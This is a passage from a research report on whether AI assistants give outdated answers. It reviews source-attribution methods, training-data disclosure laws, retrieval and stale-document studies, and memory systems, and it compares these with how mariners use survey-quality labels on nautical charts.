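where p is the probability that the model already gives the token. If the model predicts "Paris" with 99% probability, the factor is 0.01, and the word that states the fact hardly counts. When the researchers removed this factor and used only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Their model learned the facts in fine-tuning, which uses far less text than pretraining. Most tests on large models also use fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a method called LoRIF reaches 70 billion parameters, but the method's own paper, *LoRIF* (2026), leaves validation at pretraining scale to future work. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reaches 32 billion, also on fine-tuning data. In fine-tuning, form can matter more than content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based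 Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that gradients were similar for unrelated questions with the same answer format, but not for the same questions in different formats.

For pretraining, *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results. Its method estimates how training on different subsets of the data would shift a model's activations, which avoids computing gradients for every document. On a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens, it took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52.3 for a gradient method. Its predictions of how the choice of training data affects the model correlated with the reference results at only 0.17, where 1 is perfect. The gradient method reached 0.11, so neither is accurate enough to identify the source of an individual claim.

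### Training a model to name its source

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tag its answers with the dataset they were learned from. Each dataset has its own tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model learns from every example in two forms. One is the question and its answer, and the other adds a trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Ordinary users therefore get only the answer, while a developer who adds the trigger also gets the tag.

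The researchers tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, including one about invented authors and one of medical questions. On questions held back from training, the tag was right 95.9% of the time for Llama 3 and 95.7% for Qwen 3, averaged over the datasets. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, trained to sort answers by dataset, did slightly better, at 98.0% and 98.6%.

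That comparison is a reason for doubt. The classifier has no access to the model's weights, so it must rely on what material from each dataset looks like. The tagged model may do the same and give every question about symptoms the medical tag, wherever it learned the answer. Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect what the model has learned, because they stayed accurate when the questions changed. The tag was right every time on reworded questions about the invented authors. But those authors appear in only one dataset, so their names alone are enough to pick the right tag. A harder test would split the facts about each author at random between two datasets.

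None of the tags stood for a date. A developer could tag news articles by year, but the same fact often appears in several years. Suppose reports name Berg as minister from 2020 to 2024, and most of them date from 2021. A model trained on these tags would probably answer "2021" most often, although the reader needs to know that reports still named Berg in 2024. Asking repeatedly might bring up the other years. When an answer drew on two sources, both tags appeared within ten attempts at least 99.6% of the time, but that test didn't penalise wrong tags. Mo and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. A developer can't add it to a model without training the model further.

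### Telling a source from a look-alike

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) look for supporting documents instead. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about made-up people, places and things. They trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles, then asked the models short questions about each article. A tracing method had to find the article that supported the model's answer.

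To make this harder, the researchers added decoys, which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that only matches topics would rank these decoys highly. The researchers also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly.

Their best method is a small network that learns to match answers with documents. They trained it on 80% of the articles, with decoys among the wrong choices, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often the top ten results included a genuine source, which could be a paraphrase of the article.

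| Form of the question | Best of 11 text-search methods | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The network improves on text search, but it still misses nearly a quarter of the sources for plain questions and more than four fifths for indirect ones. It also chose from only thousands of articles and their variants, while OLMo's training text has 3.2 billion documents, many more of which would resemble any given answer. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof that the document caused the answer.

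They did not test dates either. If the developer had recorded dates, a correctly identified document would provide one, but a list of ten candidates could provide ten different ones. For a fact that can change, the most useful date is that of the newest training document that supports it. A developer that had kept the dates could search the training text for the claim, have a second model check which passages support it, and report the date of the newest one. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary text search would be a good start. A label such as "last supported in March 2024" would not explain why the model gave the answer, and a search of today's web might find a newer page, but the label would still be quite informative.

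### What the law makes developers disclose

For most commercial models, outsiders get only the summaries that the law requires. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Providers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they place a model on the EU market. The template's general section covers the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5, which gave July 2026 as a collection date, is one of these required summaries.

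California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected the data and whether collection continues, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

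Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026). By May, xAI had asked an appeals court to reverse the refusal, as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the policy group CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026.

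Even a complete summary of this kind couldn't be used to label individual claims. Suppose a developer discloses a web crawl that ran from January 2023 to June 2026. A claim could come from any of billions of pages in it, including one written in 1998. Knowing which dataset a claim came from would often add little. OLMo's pretraining collection accounts for 99% of the model's training tokens, so a label naming it would apply to almost every fact, whether current or outdated.

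## Does looking things up keep answers current?

Retrieval lets an assistant answer from a page published this morning and show the reader its date. Chatbots that search the web now get most questions about the day's news right. But a search can return a page that is years out of date, and models often follow it even when their stored knowledge is correct.

### Where a page's age gets lost

A search-equipped assistant usually takes four steps:

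1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from stored knowledge.
2. It writes a query.
3. A search system ranks pages or passages and gives the model the text of the best few.
4. The model writes an answer from that text and from whatever it has stored.

A model must first decide whether to search. If it mistakes a changeable fact for a permanent one, it may give the answer it learned in training and never look for a newer one. A drift probe like Elbadry and colleagues' could in theory trigger the search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), whose current version includes runs from August 2026, tested how well models make this decision. On questions about facts from before May 2024, GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it chose not to search, so it chose fairly well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 79% of the time without searching, about the same as when it searched once.

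Search helped overall, even though the models could have stored these older facts. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73% to 87%. The models did worse on 288 questions whose answers had changed after their training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. With up to two searches per question, GPT-5 got 71% right and Sonnet 4.6 got 66%. When Kale gave the same models results from a separate Google Search pipeline, they got 91% and 88%. The right pages were evidently available, and most failures came from poorly worded queries and poorly chosen sources.

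A model can write a search query based on outdated knowledge. If someone asks who won the election in Portugal, a model whose knowledge ends in 2024 might search for "Portugal election result 2024" and find an accurate page about that election, even though a more recent one has been held.

The third step often favours similar wording over current content. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then rank passages by how closely their lists match the question's:

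cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and 1 means they point in the same direction. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose deadline changes from 30 days to 60, and points out that both versions match a question about the deadline almost equally well, so the ranking can't show which one applies.

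In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured how similar sentences were to an earlier fact, using a small set of sentence pairs. Sentences that contradicted the fact had an average similarity of 0.81, and sentences that restated it had 0.80. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" alters less of a sentence than rephrasing it does. Web search engines also use signals besides similarity, which can include a page's age, but their formulas are not public.

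Even a system that takes dates into account depends on the dates it receives. Some pages have none. Others show the date of the latest edit, so correcting a typo can make a ten-year-old page look new. A copy on another website may show the date it was copied. If the system passes only the main text to the model, it may drop a correct date in the page's header.

When writing its answer, the model can present an old report as current. In 2025, the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

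### How current are real assistants?

The bird flu answer comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

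In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, more than five weeks after his death on 21 April. The three errors seem to have arisen at different steps:

- Gemini gave no link and advised the user to look on the Dutch broadcaster's website, which suggests that it answered from stored knowledge.
- ChatGPT supported part of its answer with Wikipedia's article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which has nothing to do with the question.
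- Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis. It wrote that he was the current pope and also that he had died on 21 April, so it had the information it needed and still gave the wrong name.

Assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. Sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account.

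The study did not count outdated answers separately, so it doesn't measure how often assistants give them. The assistants were also told to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made good sources harder to find. The graders worked for the broadcasters, which had an interest in how their material was used. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart.

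The EBU said in its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A newer audit is a better measure of how well chatbots find fresh news. For two weeks in February 2026, Stanford researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC reports and put them to six chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot failed to find a relevant page, and in another 33% it answered from a different source on a similar subject. When the chatbots found the right page, they almost always took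 the right answer from it.

Thin coverage can be a problem for search as well as for stored knowledge. Average accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89% to 91% on questions from the other five services. One question was what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site instead and answered 10%.

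Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The questions asked for details from that day's articles, which old pages would rarely contain, so they tested whether a chatbot could find new pages more than whether it could reject outdated ones.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

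Search can also make models less likely to decline questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found this effect, even though search generally raised accuracy on questions that did have one. Models declined more often when the search results included evidence that no answer existed. In Kale's tests, models' stated confidence rose too much when they could search. An assistant that has searched may therefore give an outdated answer more confidently than one that hasn't.

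### When an old document overturns a correct answer

Models readily follow pages they find, which is a weakness when a page is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which established guidance had reversed: 100 from law, 87 from medicine, 70 from online platform policies and 60 from software. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta blockers routinely after a heart attack, even if the patient's heart still pumped normally, but that is no longer standard advice.

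For each case, the researchers prepared an outdated and a current document from dated official sources, in the same format. They first asked each question without a document and kept only those the model got right. Then they added the outdated document and asked again:

poisoning rate = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document

The most detailed tests used two small models and the medical questions. With a neutral prompt that gave only the document's year and recommendation, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). When a second prompt instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, Llama lost 35 (66%) and Qwen lost 38 (75%).

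The table gives poisoning rates for all four subjects when the model was instructed in the prompt to follow the document. GPT-5.5's results come from a separate stress test, apparently with the same instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
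| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned nearly nine in ten of its correct medical answers. The share overturned was much lower for software and platform policy, though those figures come from very few questions.

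The higher rates are partly due to models following an old document because the prompt told them to. Developers have a reason to give such instructions, because a chatbot that answers only from a company's documents is less likely to invent things, but it will also repeat any outdated information in them. The neutral rates better measure a model's own judgement. Outside medicine, they were 15% to 17% for the small Llama model and 29% to 44% for the small Qwen model.

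Having models answer without documents would not be safer. Without one, the 12 models in the main comparison got between 61% and 90% of the recent medical reversals right. With the current document, each of the six open models that the researchers tested this way got at least 86 of the 87 right. However, the models also followed old evidence far too often.

However, the documents were only one line long. A real web page might have a notice that the guidance has been withdrawn, or mention an old drug that makes the page's age obvious. An assistant would also usually get several pages, some of them current. The percentages therefore don't show how often this happens to ordinary users.

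### Publication dates and end dates

The outdated and current documents contained different recommendations, so something other than their age might have affected the results. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals with a clear end date and gave the models each old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked.

For example, US courts were supposed to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws until the Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. A description of the rule from 2010 is right for a question dated 2015 but wrong for one dated 2025. A model that takes time into account should give different answers to the two questions.

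When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When it also stated in a sentence when the old evidence had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47. Both switched in all 50 when the same information was in a small table.

The low figures are not as bad as they look, because two dates alone don't show whether information is out of date. A legal rule described in 2010 may still apply in 2025. A model can identify that the rule has ended only if its training text covered the change or the prompt mentions it. But the same two models gave the current answer to 70% and 74% of the recent medical reversals without help, so they could probably have used more of their stored knowledge.

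The high figures are also less impressive than they look, because once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare it with the date of the question. This still helps developers, since it replaces a difficult judgement with an easy comparison. A validity interval, with a start date and an end date, is therefore much more useful to a large model than a publication date.

Small models benefited less. The researchers took the share of old answers while the evidence was valid and subtracted the share after it expired, so perfect switching would score 100 points. With dates alone, the two small models scored 4 and 6. With an end date, they scored between 18 and 42, depending on the model and format.

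Asking a model to label a document as current or outdated is a poor substitute for an end date. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B did better, calling 76 of the outdated documents "uncertain" and 86 of the current ones "current", although it may have treated older years as doubtful. In both models, the label had little effect on the answer. When the prompt told Qwen to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 36 of the 49 questions whose document it had called "uncertain".

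End dates are harder to get than publication dates. When a guideline is published, usually nobody knows when it will be replaced, so the end date has to come from a later source, such as the new guideline or a public register. Laws, official guidance and software often have numbered versions, which a system can use to work out when each one ended. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks such versions, and reports that VersionRAG got 90% of questions about changing documents right, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. Nobody keeps a similar register for most news articles and blog posts.

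### Moving newer pages up the ranking

Where only publication dates exist, a system can at least prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders the search results before the model gets them. It takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the text mentions that something has been replaced and 0 otherwise.

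Suppose there are two pages, one from 2012 with a similarity of 0.85 and one from 2024 with a similarity of 0.75, and neither mentions a replacement. Similarity alone puts the old page first. The re-ranker reverses the order, giving the old page 0.425 and the new page 0.875. But if an editor fixes a typo on the old page and its date changes to 2026, the old page gets 0.925 and the 2024 page gets 0.375. The old page then leads by 0.55, compared with 0.10 on similarity alone.

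The researchers gave the system one current and two outdated documents per question and measured poisoning in medicine and law, using Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four results and rose slightly in the other. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

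Even with correct dates, poisoning fell only to 53–61%. A stricter rule might do better. In an earlier, idealised test, GPT-4o's poisoned answers fell from 16 of 66 to none with a recency rule and a correctly dated current document.

Favoring recent documents too heavily causes other problems, because the newest document may be about something else. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested a model on software facts and sorted the search results by when the system had received them. The model gave the old value for under 1% of the questions, mainly because it attempted only 72 of 130. Newer statements on other subjects had probably pushed the ones it needed out of the results.

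*Chronofy* (2026) proposes a gentler method, which applies the survival calculation for stored facts to documents. It measures time from the source's date instead of the model's cutoff, then multiplies the result of the calculation by the quality of the evidence to get a validity score. *Chronofy* also caps an answer's confidence at the score of its weakest piece of evidence. This cap can be too high. If an answer depends on two independent facts with validity scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the chance that both hold is 0.42, but the cap is 0.6.

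### Memories that retire old facts

A more drastic remedy is to remove outdated facts before the model can read them. MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents, does this by recording the period during which each simple fact is valid. The figures for MemStrata come from Yadav, whose company makes it.

The program breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the program closes the old entry and opens a new one. With invented dates, a change to a software setting would look like this:

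| Setting | Value | Valid from | Valid to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session timeout | 1800 seconds | 3 March | 10 June |
| Session timeout | 3600 seconds | 10 June | – |

A search for the current value returns only the second entry. The first stays in the records, where it could later help answer questions about the past.

In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary retrieval on 90 changes to software facts, using a 7-billion-parameter model. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval, depending on the kind of change, and 0% to 3% of the time with MemStrata.

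The paper's main comparison, 95% to 100% accuracy for MemStrata against 20% to 47% for a model with ordinary retrieval, overstates MemStrata's advantage because the other model often declined to answer. When it had to answer, it got 63% to 85% right. The test also suited MemStrata, since the old and new statements were identical except for the value, and the order of arrival always showed which was newer. On messier sentences, MemStrata extracted the facts correctly only about 44% of the time.

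Yadav's follow-up paper, *When Old Facts Return*, exposed a more basic weakness in MemStrata. The program was 98.5% accurate on 130 changes taken from real software fixes. It then reread all the old statements, as an agent might when it reopens an old file, mistook them for new changes and restored the old values. Accuracy fell to 10.8%. A rule against restoring a retired value brought it back to 97.7%.

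But sometimes an old value returns. Suppose a memory receives a statement that Anna Berg is health minister, then one that Jonas Lund is, and then another that Berg is. The last statement may come from an old article, or Berg may be back in office. The names arrive in the same order in both cases, so no rule based on that order alone can be right in both. The new rule would be wrong if Berg were back in office.

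The follow-up also seems to conflict with Ahmed and colleagues on whether to show the model the old fact. The model in Yadav's test got 95% right when the prompt gave only the current value, but 85% when it gave both in the form "was A; is now B". Model size probably explains the conflict, because Yadav's model had 7 billion parameters and the small models in the other study also made poor use of end dates. It may be safer to leave out the old fact for a small model, while a large one can probably handle it along with its interval.

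MemStrata's method works only for facts with a single value that a new value can replace. Yadav started with 707 software fixes, and the program accepted 130 as changes of this kind. Most of the others seemed to change how the software behaves. For such changes, Yadav recommends discarding the old summary and fetching the current code.

To handle a real return such as Berg's, the memory has to record when the change took effect and whether the source has the authority to announce it. An official notice of Berg's reappointment could then reopen her entry, but an article from her first term could not, even if the program had just read it.

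## What have mariners done with survey-quality labels?

An end date or a confidence grade helps only if the reader takes it into account. Mariners have had such labels for much longer than chatbot users, and in 2011 the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) asked mariners what they did with the labels. Most said they used the quality diagrams on paper charts, but more than three quarters of those with electronic charts ignored the equivalent display.

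Sam Harper of the UK Hydrographic Office analysed 574 responses from professional and leisure mariners. According to IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012), 74% of the respondents had more than ten years' navigation experience, though the report's cover letter gives 67%.

| Label | Use it | Don't use it | Share who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source or reliability diagram, paper charts | 296 | 109 | 73% |
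| Zone of confidence (ZOC) diagram, paper charts | 82 | 27 | 75% |
| CATZOC display, electronic charts | 44 | 149 | 23% |

Because the ZOC diagram and the CATZOC display give the same grades, IHO concluded that mariners disliked the digital form of the label, not the idea of a single grade.

Part of the gap may come from how Harper asked the questions. He asked the paper-chart question only of people who had said their charts carried a diagram, which left out anyone who had never noticed it. The reports describe no such filter for electronic charts. But even if another 109 mariners had a ZOC diagram without noticing it, the share who used it would be 82 out of 218, or 38%, still well above 23%.

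All of these figures are also self-reported, and mariners who answer a questionnaire about chart quality probably care about it more than most. The figures predate July 2012, when international rules began to make electronic chart systems compulsory on large ships, so today's crews may behave differently.

### Familiar routes and trusted charts

Harper asked those who ignored the paper diagrams why. The reason they chose most often from his list was that they had travelled the same route many times. The most common write-in reason was "I trust that the charts are correct". Others relied on the pilot's local knowledge, or on experience and instruments.

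Trusting the chart is a circular reason, because the diagram's purpose is to show how far to trust the chart. A familiar route is a better reason, since a ship that has passed safely has in effect tested the water along its track, though only down to its draught, the depth of its keel below the surface.

MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Indian Partnership* (2024), a summary by the UK's marine accident investigators, describes a ship that almost certainly struck an uncharted shoal in Indonesia in April 2023, where the chart showed about 60 metres of water. The ship was carrying bauxite north on the reverse of its earlier southbound track, with a draught of 18.2 metres. It had gone south without cargo, with a draught of 8.9 metres. The UK Hydrographic Office has since announced a reported depth of 18.3 metres at that position, so the ship could easily have passed over the same shoal on the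 way south without touching it.

### Recognising a symbol and knowing what it means

The questionnaire also tested whether mariners understood the smaller quality signs on paper charts. Mariners first said whether they knew what a sign meant, and those who said yes then had to explain it. Of those asked about the symbol for a potentially dangerous wreck, 98% said they knew it and 76% of that group explained it correctly, so roughly 74% understood it.

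| Sign | Say they understand it | Of those, explain it correctly | Understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dredged to" note | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| "Unsurveyed" note | 88% | 94% | 83% |
| Potentially dangerous wreck | 98% | 76% | 74% |
| Dotted danger line | 76% | 44% | 33% |
| Note on a discontinuity between surveys | 53% | 55% | 29% |
| Depth in upright figures | 44% | 36% | 16% |

Charts normally print depths in sloping figures. Upright figures mark a depth that is unreliable or comes from a smaller-scale source, but many mariners had not noticed the difference. Many of those who had noticed it thought the upright figures were in other units, such as feet instead of metres.

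In IHO's *Action 34 arising from 8th CSPCWG meeting* (2012), Andrew Heath-Coleman, secretary of IHO's paper chart group, regraded some of the answers. He accepted any answer that would lead a mariner to act correctly, whereas Harper had wanted the full definition. Even by this looser standard, only about 25% understood the upright figures. He thought the true share might be lower, because many correct answers repeated the official key to chart symbols almost word for word, and one respondent admitted to looking it up.

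The charts were partly to blame. American charts in feet or fathoms use upright figures for ordinary depths, while Norwegian charts use them for dangerous shoals, so a sailor who moves between them has to learn different meanings for the same typeface.

The other results are less reliable. The question about the danger line already called it a danger line, and many people seem to have tried to explain the particular examples beside it instead. Heath-Coleman found that about 67% of the explanations conveyed the idea of danger, and he dismissed the 33% in the table as the product of a flawed question. Another question asked about five abbreviations at once, so someone who knew four of them may have answered no. The answers on notes about discoloured water were corrupted. Both men acknowledged that the marking was subjective.

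These objections don't undermine the result for upright figures, because it stays low under both ways of marking. It is good evidence against using a small difference in type as a warning. The plain-word labels "Dredged to" and "Unsurveyed" did much better, but the note on discontinuities shows that words alone aren't enough. Heath-Coleman suggested that "surveys do not match" would be clearer.

### Why the label did worse on a screen

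A paper chart has its diagram printed on it. The electronic chart system (ECDIS) on a ship's bridge shows the CATZOC layer only if someone switches it on from a menu.

Once it is on, the layer covers each area with a pattern of stars, using more stars for better surveys. IHO's *User survey results on five alternative QoBD coding schemes* (2022), a set of slides, lists the drawbacks: the stars hide depth figures, may not fit into small areas and dominate the screen. They also stand out most where the data are best, which draws attention away from the water that needs the most care.

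Mariners also have to work out for themselves how to act on a grade. In a C area, a charted rock may be 500 metres from its true position, and the mariner has to remember that figure and keep the route far enough away. ECDIS could do this itself, since it already checks routes for dangers. After the tanker *Pazifik* grounded in a C area off Indonesia in 2018, German investigators called the omission of CATZOC from route planning and alarms ECDIS's "biggest shortcoming", according to Nautilus Federation's *ECDIS blamed for LNG carrier grounding off Indonesia*.

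The lack of instructions can't explain why the label did worse on a screen, because a paper ZOC diagram gives none either. The hidden layer and the stars are more likely causes, but the questionnaire didn't test them separately, and Harper's published reasons for ignoring the labels concern only paper charts.

### The grounding of the *Nova Cura*

The Dutch Safety Board's *Digital navigation* (2017) describes an accident in which nobody consulted the survey-quality grade. On 20 April 2016, the Dutch freighter *Nova Cura* was carrying steel from the Black Sea to Aliaga in Turkey. The captain changed to a shorter route north of Lesbos so that the ship could load a container that afternoon, but did not repeat the voyage preparations. On the morning of the accident, the first mate noted that a turning point was close to a charted reef. The captain moved it from 415 metres to between 500 and 600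 metres from the reef.

At 09:55 the ship hit the reef at operating speed and was a total loss. The screen showed 112 metres of water there, but the reef was about 400 metres south of its charted position. The Greek hydrographic office had surveyed the area in 1967. In 2004 it made the electronic chart from the old paper one and graded it U, for unassessed.

The captain had 26 years' experience at sea, and the ship's officers had taken a course in ECDIS. But neither the captain nor the second mate, who had planned the original route, knew the chart's grade, and the Board attributed this to unfamiliarity with CATZOC. The Board also found that the CATZOC layer was off by default and cluttered the screen when on. It advised crews to switch the layer on briefly while planning, and again if the route changes.

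The grade was one of several missed chances to save the ship. From a U, the captain would have learned that nobody had assessed the data, but not how far off a charted position might be. If the area had been graded C, the tolerance of 500 metres would have covered the actual error in the reef's position. The survey year would have been a more useful clue, and ECDIS did hold information on the chart's history, though sometimes several menus down. The crew also misread or overlooked other warnings, including two lighthouses whose coloured beams marked the danger.

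The Board also argues that the modern display encouraged users to assume the data were modern too. Satellite positioning and the ability to zoom in made the ship's position look exact, although the reef's charted position was inexact.

Accident reports show that experienced people who need a label can be unaware of it, even when it is available and correct. The reports can't show how often the labels prevent groundings, because nobody investigates when a crew ignores a poor grade and arrives safely.

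### How much could training do?

In the 2011 questionnaire, 66% of those who answered the question said they had received too little training on data quality, and 78% wanted more. Experience at sea did not make up for the lack of training, since the share who ignored CATZOC was about the same whatever a mariner's years of service. In *The Use and Misuse of Nautical Charts*, an opinion piece in Hydro International, a hydrographer complains that colleges teach people to navigate on a chart but teach them little about how surveyors gathered its data.

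Training crews on the grades themselves is a reasonable idea, but none of these sources tested whether it changes what crews do. The *Nova Cura*'s officers had taken a general ECDIS course, which evidently wasn't enough. Written instructions may not be enough either. *Indian Partnership*'s company manual included an instruction to exercise caution in C areas, and the area was graded C on the chart, yet MAIB found that the planners had not reviewed all the relevant chart information. An instruction to "exercise caution" also doesn't specify how far to stay from a shoal.

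### Symbols that get heavier as the data get worse

IHO's data quality group decided against using the stars in S-101, the new standard for electronic charts. *Textures for Coding Bathymetric Data Quality Sectors on Electronic Navigational Chart Displays* (Kastrisios and Ware, 2022) presents replacement symbols intended to leave the chart readable, match one grade each, emphasise poor data, be easy to remember and work in day and night modes.

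Their main idea was a see-through texture that users can count. The best grade has single lines or single dots, the next has pairs, and so on, so the texture gets denser as the data get worse. They compared the lines and the dots with three schemes that used colour. A paper from their research centre at the University of New Hampshire, UNH/CCOM's *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* (2022), reports two tests:

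- In an online survey, 94 mariners, cartographers and hydrographers rated the schemes on sample charts. Lines came first, and lines and dots together received 71% of the first places in day mode and 61% in dusk mode.
- In a laboratory, 26 students had to name the grade at a marked point on a series of artificial charts, with and without a key. They were fastest and made the fewest errors with dots, followed by lines and solid colours.

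The favourite scheme was not quite the one that people read best. Survey respondents found dots less effective at emphasising poor data and in dusk mode. Transparent colours produced the slowest responses and very high error rates in the laboratory.

These results make a good case for replacing the stars. But nobody in either test had to plan a route, so the results don't show whether a mariner who correctly reads a grade of five lines will stay further from a reef.

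These studies also leave open whether the quality layer should be on by default. In 2011, mariners had favoured a colour overlay that they could call up on demand, and IHO adopted that preference as a design principle. But crews can easily leave an on-demand layer off, as happened on the *Nova Cura*. They might tolerate a lighter symbol all the time, but none of these studies compared crews who had the layer on by default with crews who did not.

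### Putting the grade into the alarms

S-101 replaces CATZOC with Quality of Bathymetric Data, which runs from 1 (best) to 5, with 6 for unassessed areas and O for oceanic water deeper than 200 metres. According to IHO's guidelines, the new measure also grades position, depth and coverage separately and records how much the seabed is likely to change over time. A mariner could tell whether a poor grade reflects imprecise positions or an incomplete search of the seabed.

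IHO's *Standards in Force* dates the current edition of S-101 from 1 January 2026. IHO's *16th Meeting of the Worldwide ENC Database Working Group (WENDWG16)* (2026) notes that use of the new products is voluntary for now. Charts in the old format remain in use during the transition.

More importantly, the label can now have an effect even if no one looks at it. IHO's *20th Meeting of the Data Quality Working Group (DQWG)* (2025) reports that new ECDIS equipment must take accuracy into account in its alarms and route checks, on both old and new charts. For example, if a route passed 400 metres from a charted rock in an area labelled C, the system could warn that the rock's position may be 500 metres out.

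How well this will work depends on which errors the system counts. In November 2025, IHO (2025) published Australia's objection that the display standard, S-98, used only horizontal accuracy and ignored the accuracy of depths. Such a check would find nothing wrong far from any charted shoal, even if the water could be 3 metres shallower than charted. IHO replied that its working groups were still discussing how to show the accuracy of depth data, and that the next edition might include vertical error. That edition took effect on 12 November 2026.

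Automatic checks also make mistakes in the grades more serious. An unassessed area has no tolerance for the system to apply, so someone has to choose one. Harper had found earlier that national offices differed considerably in how they graded old surveys. A grade can also be wrong. When the bulk carrier *Universal Durban* hit a shoal off Indonesia in 2017, the chart's data did not meet the thresholds for their grade, according to the *MV Universal Durban Final Safety Investigation Report* (2024), so an alarm that relied on that grade would have allowed too small a margin.

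## Do people act on reliability labels in AI answers?

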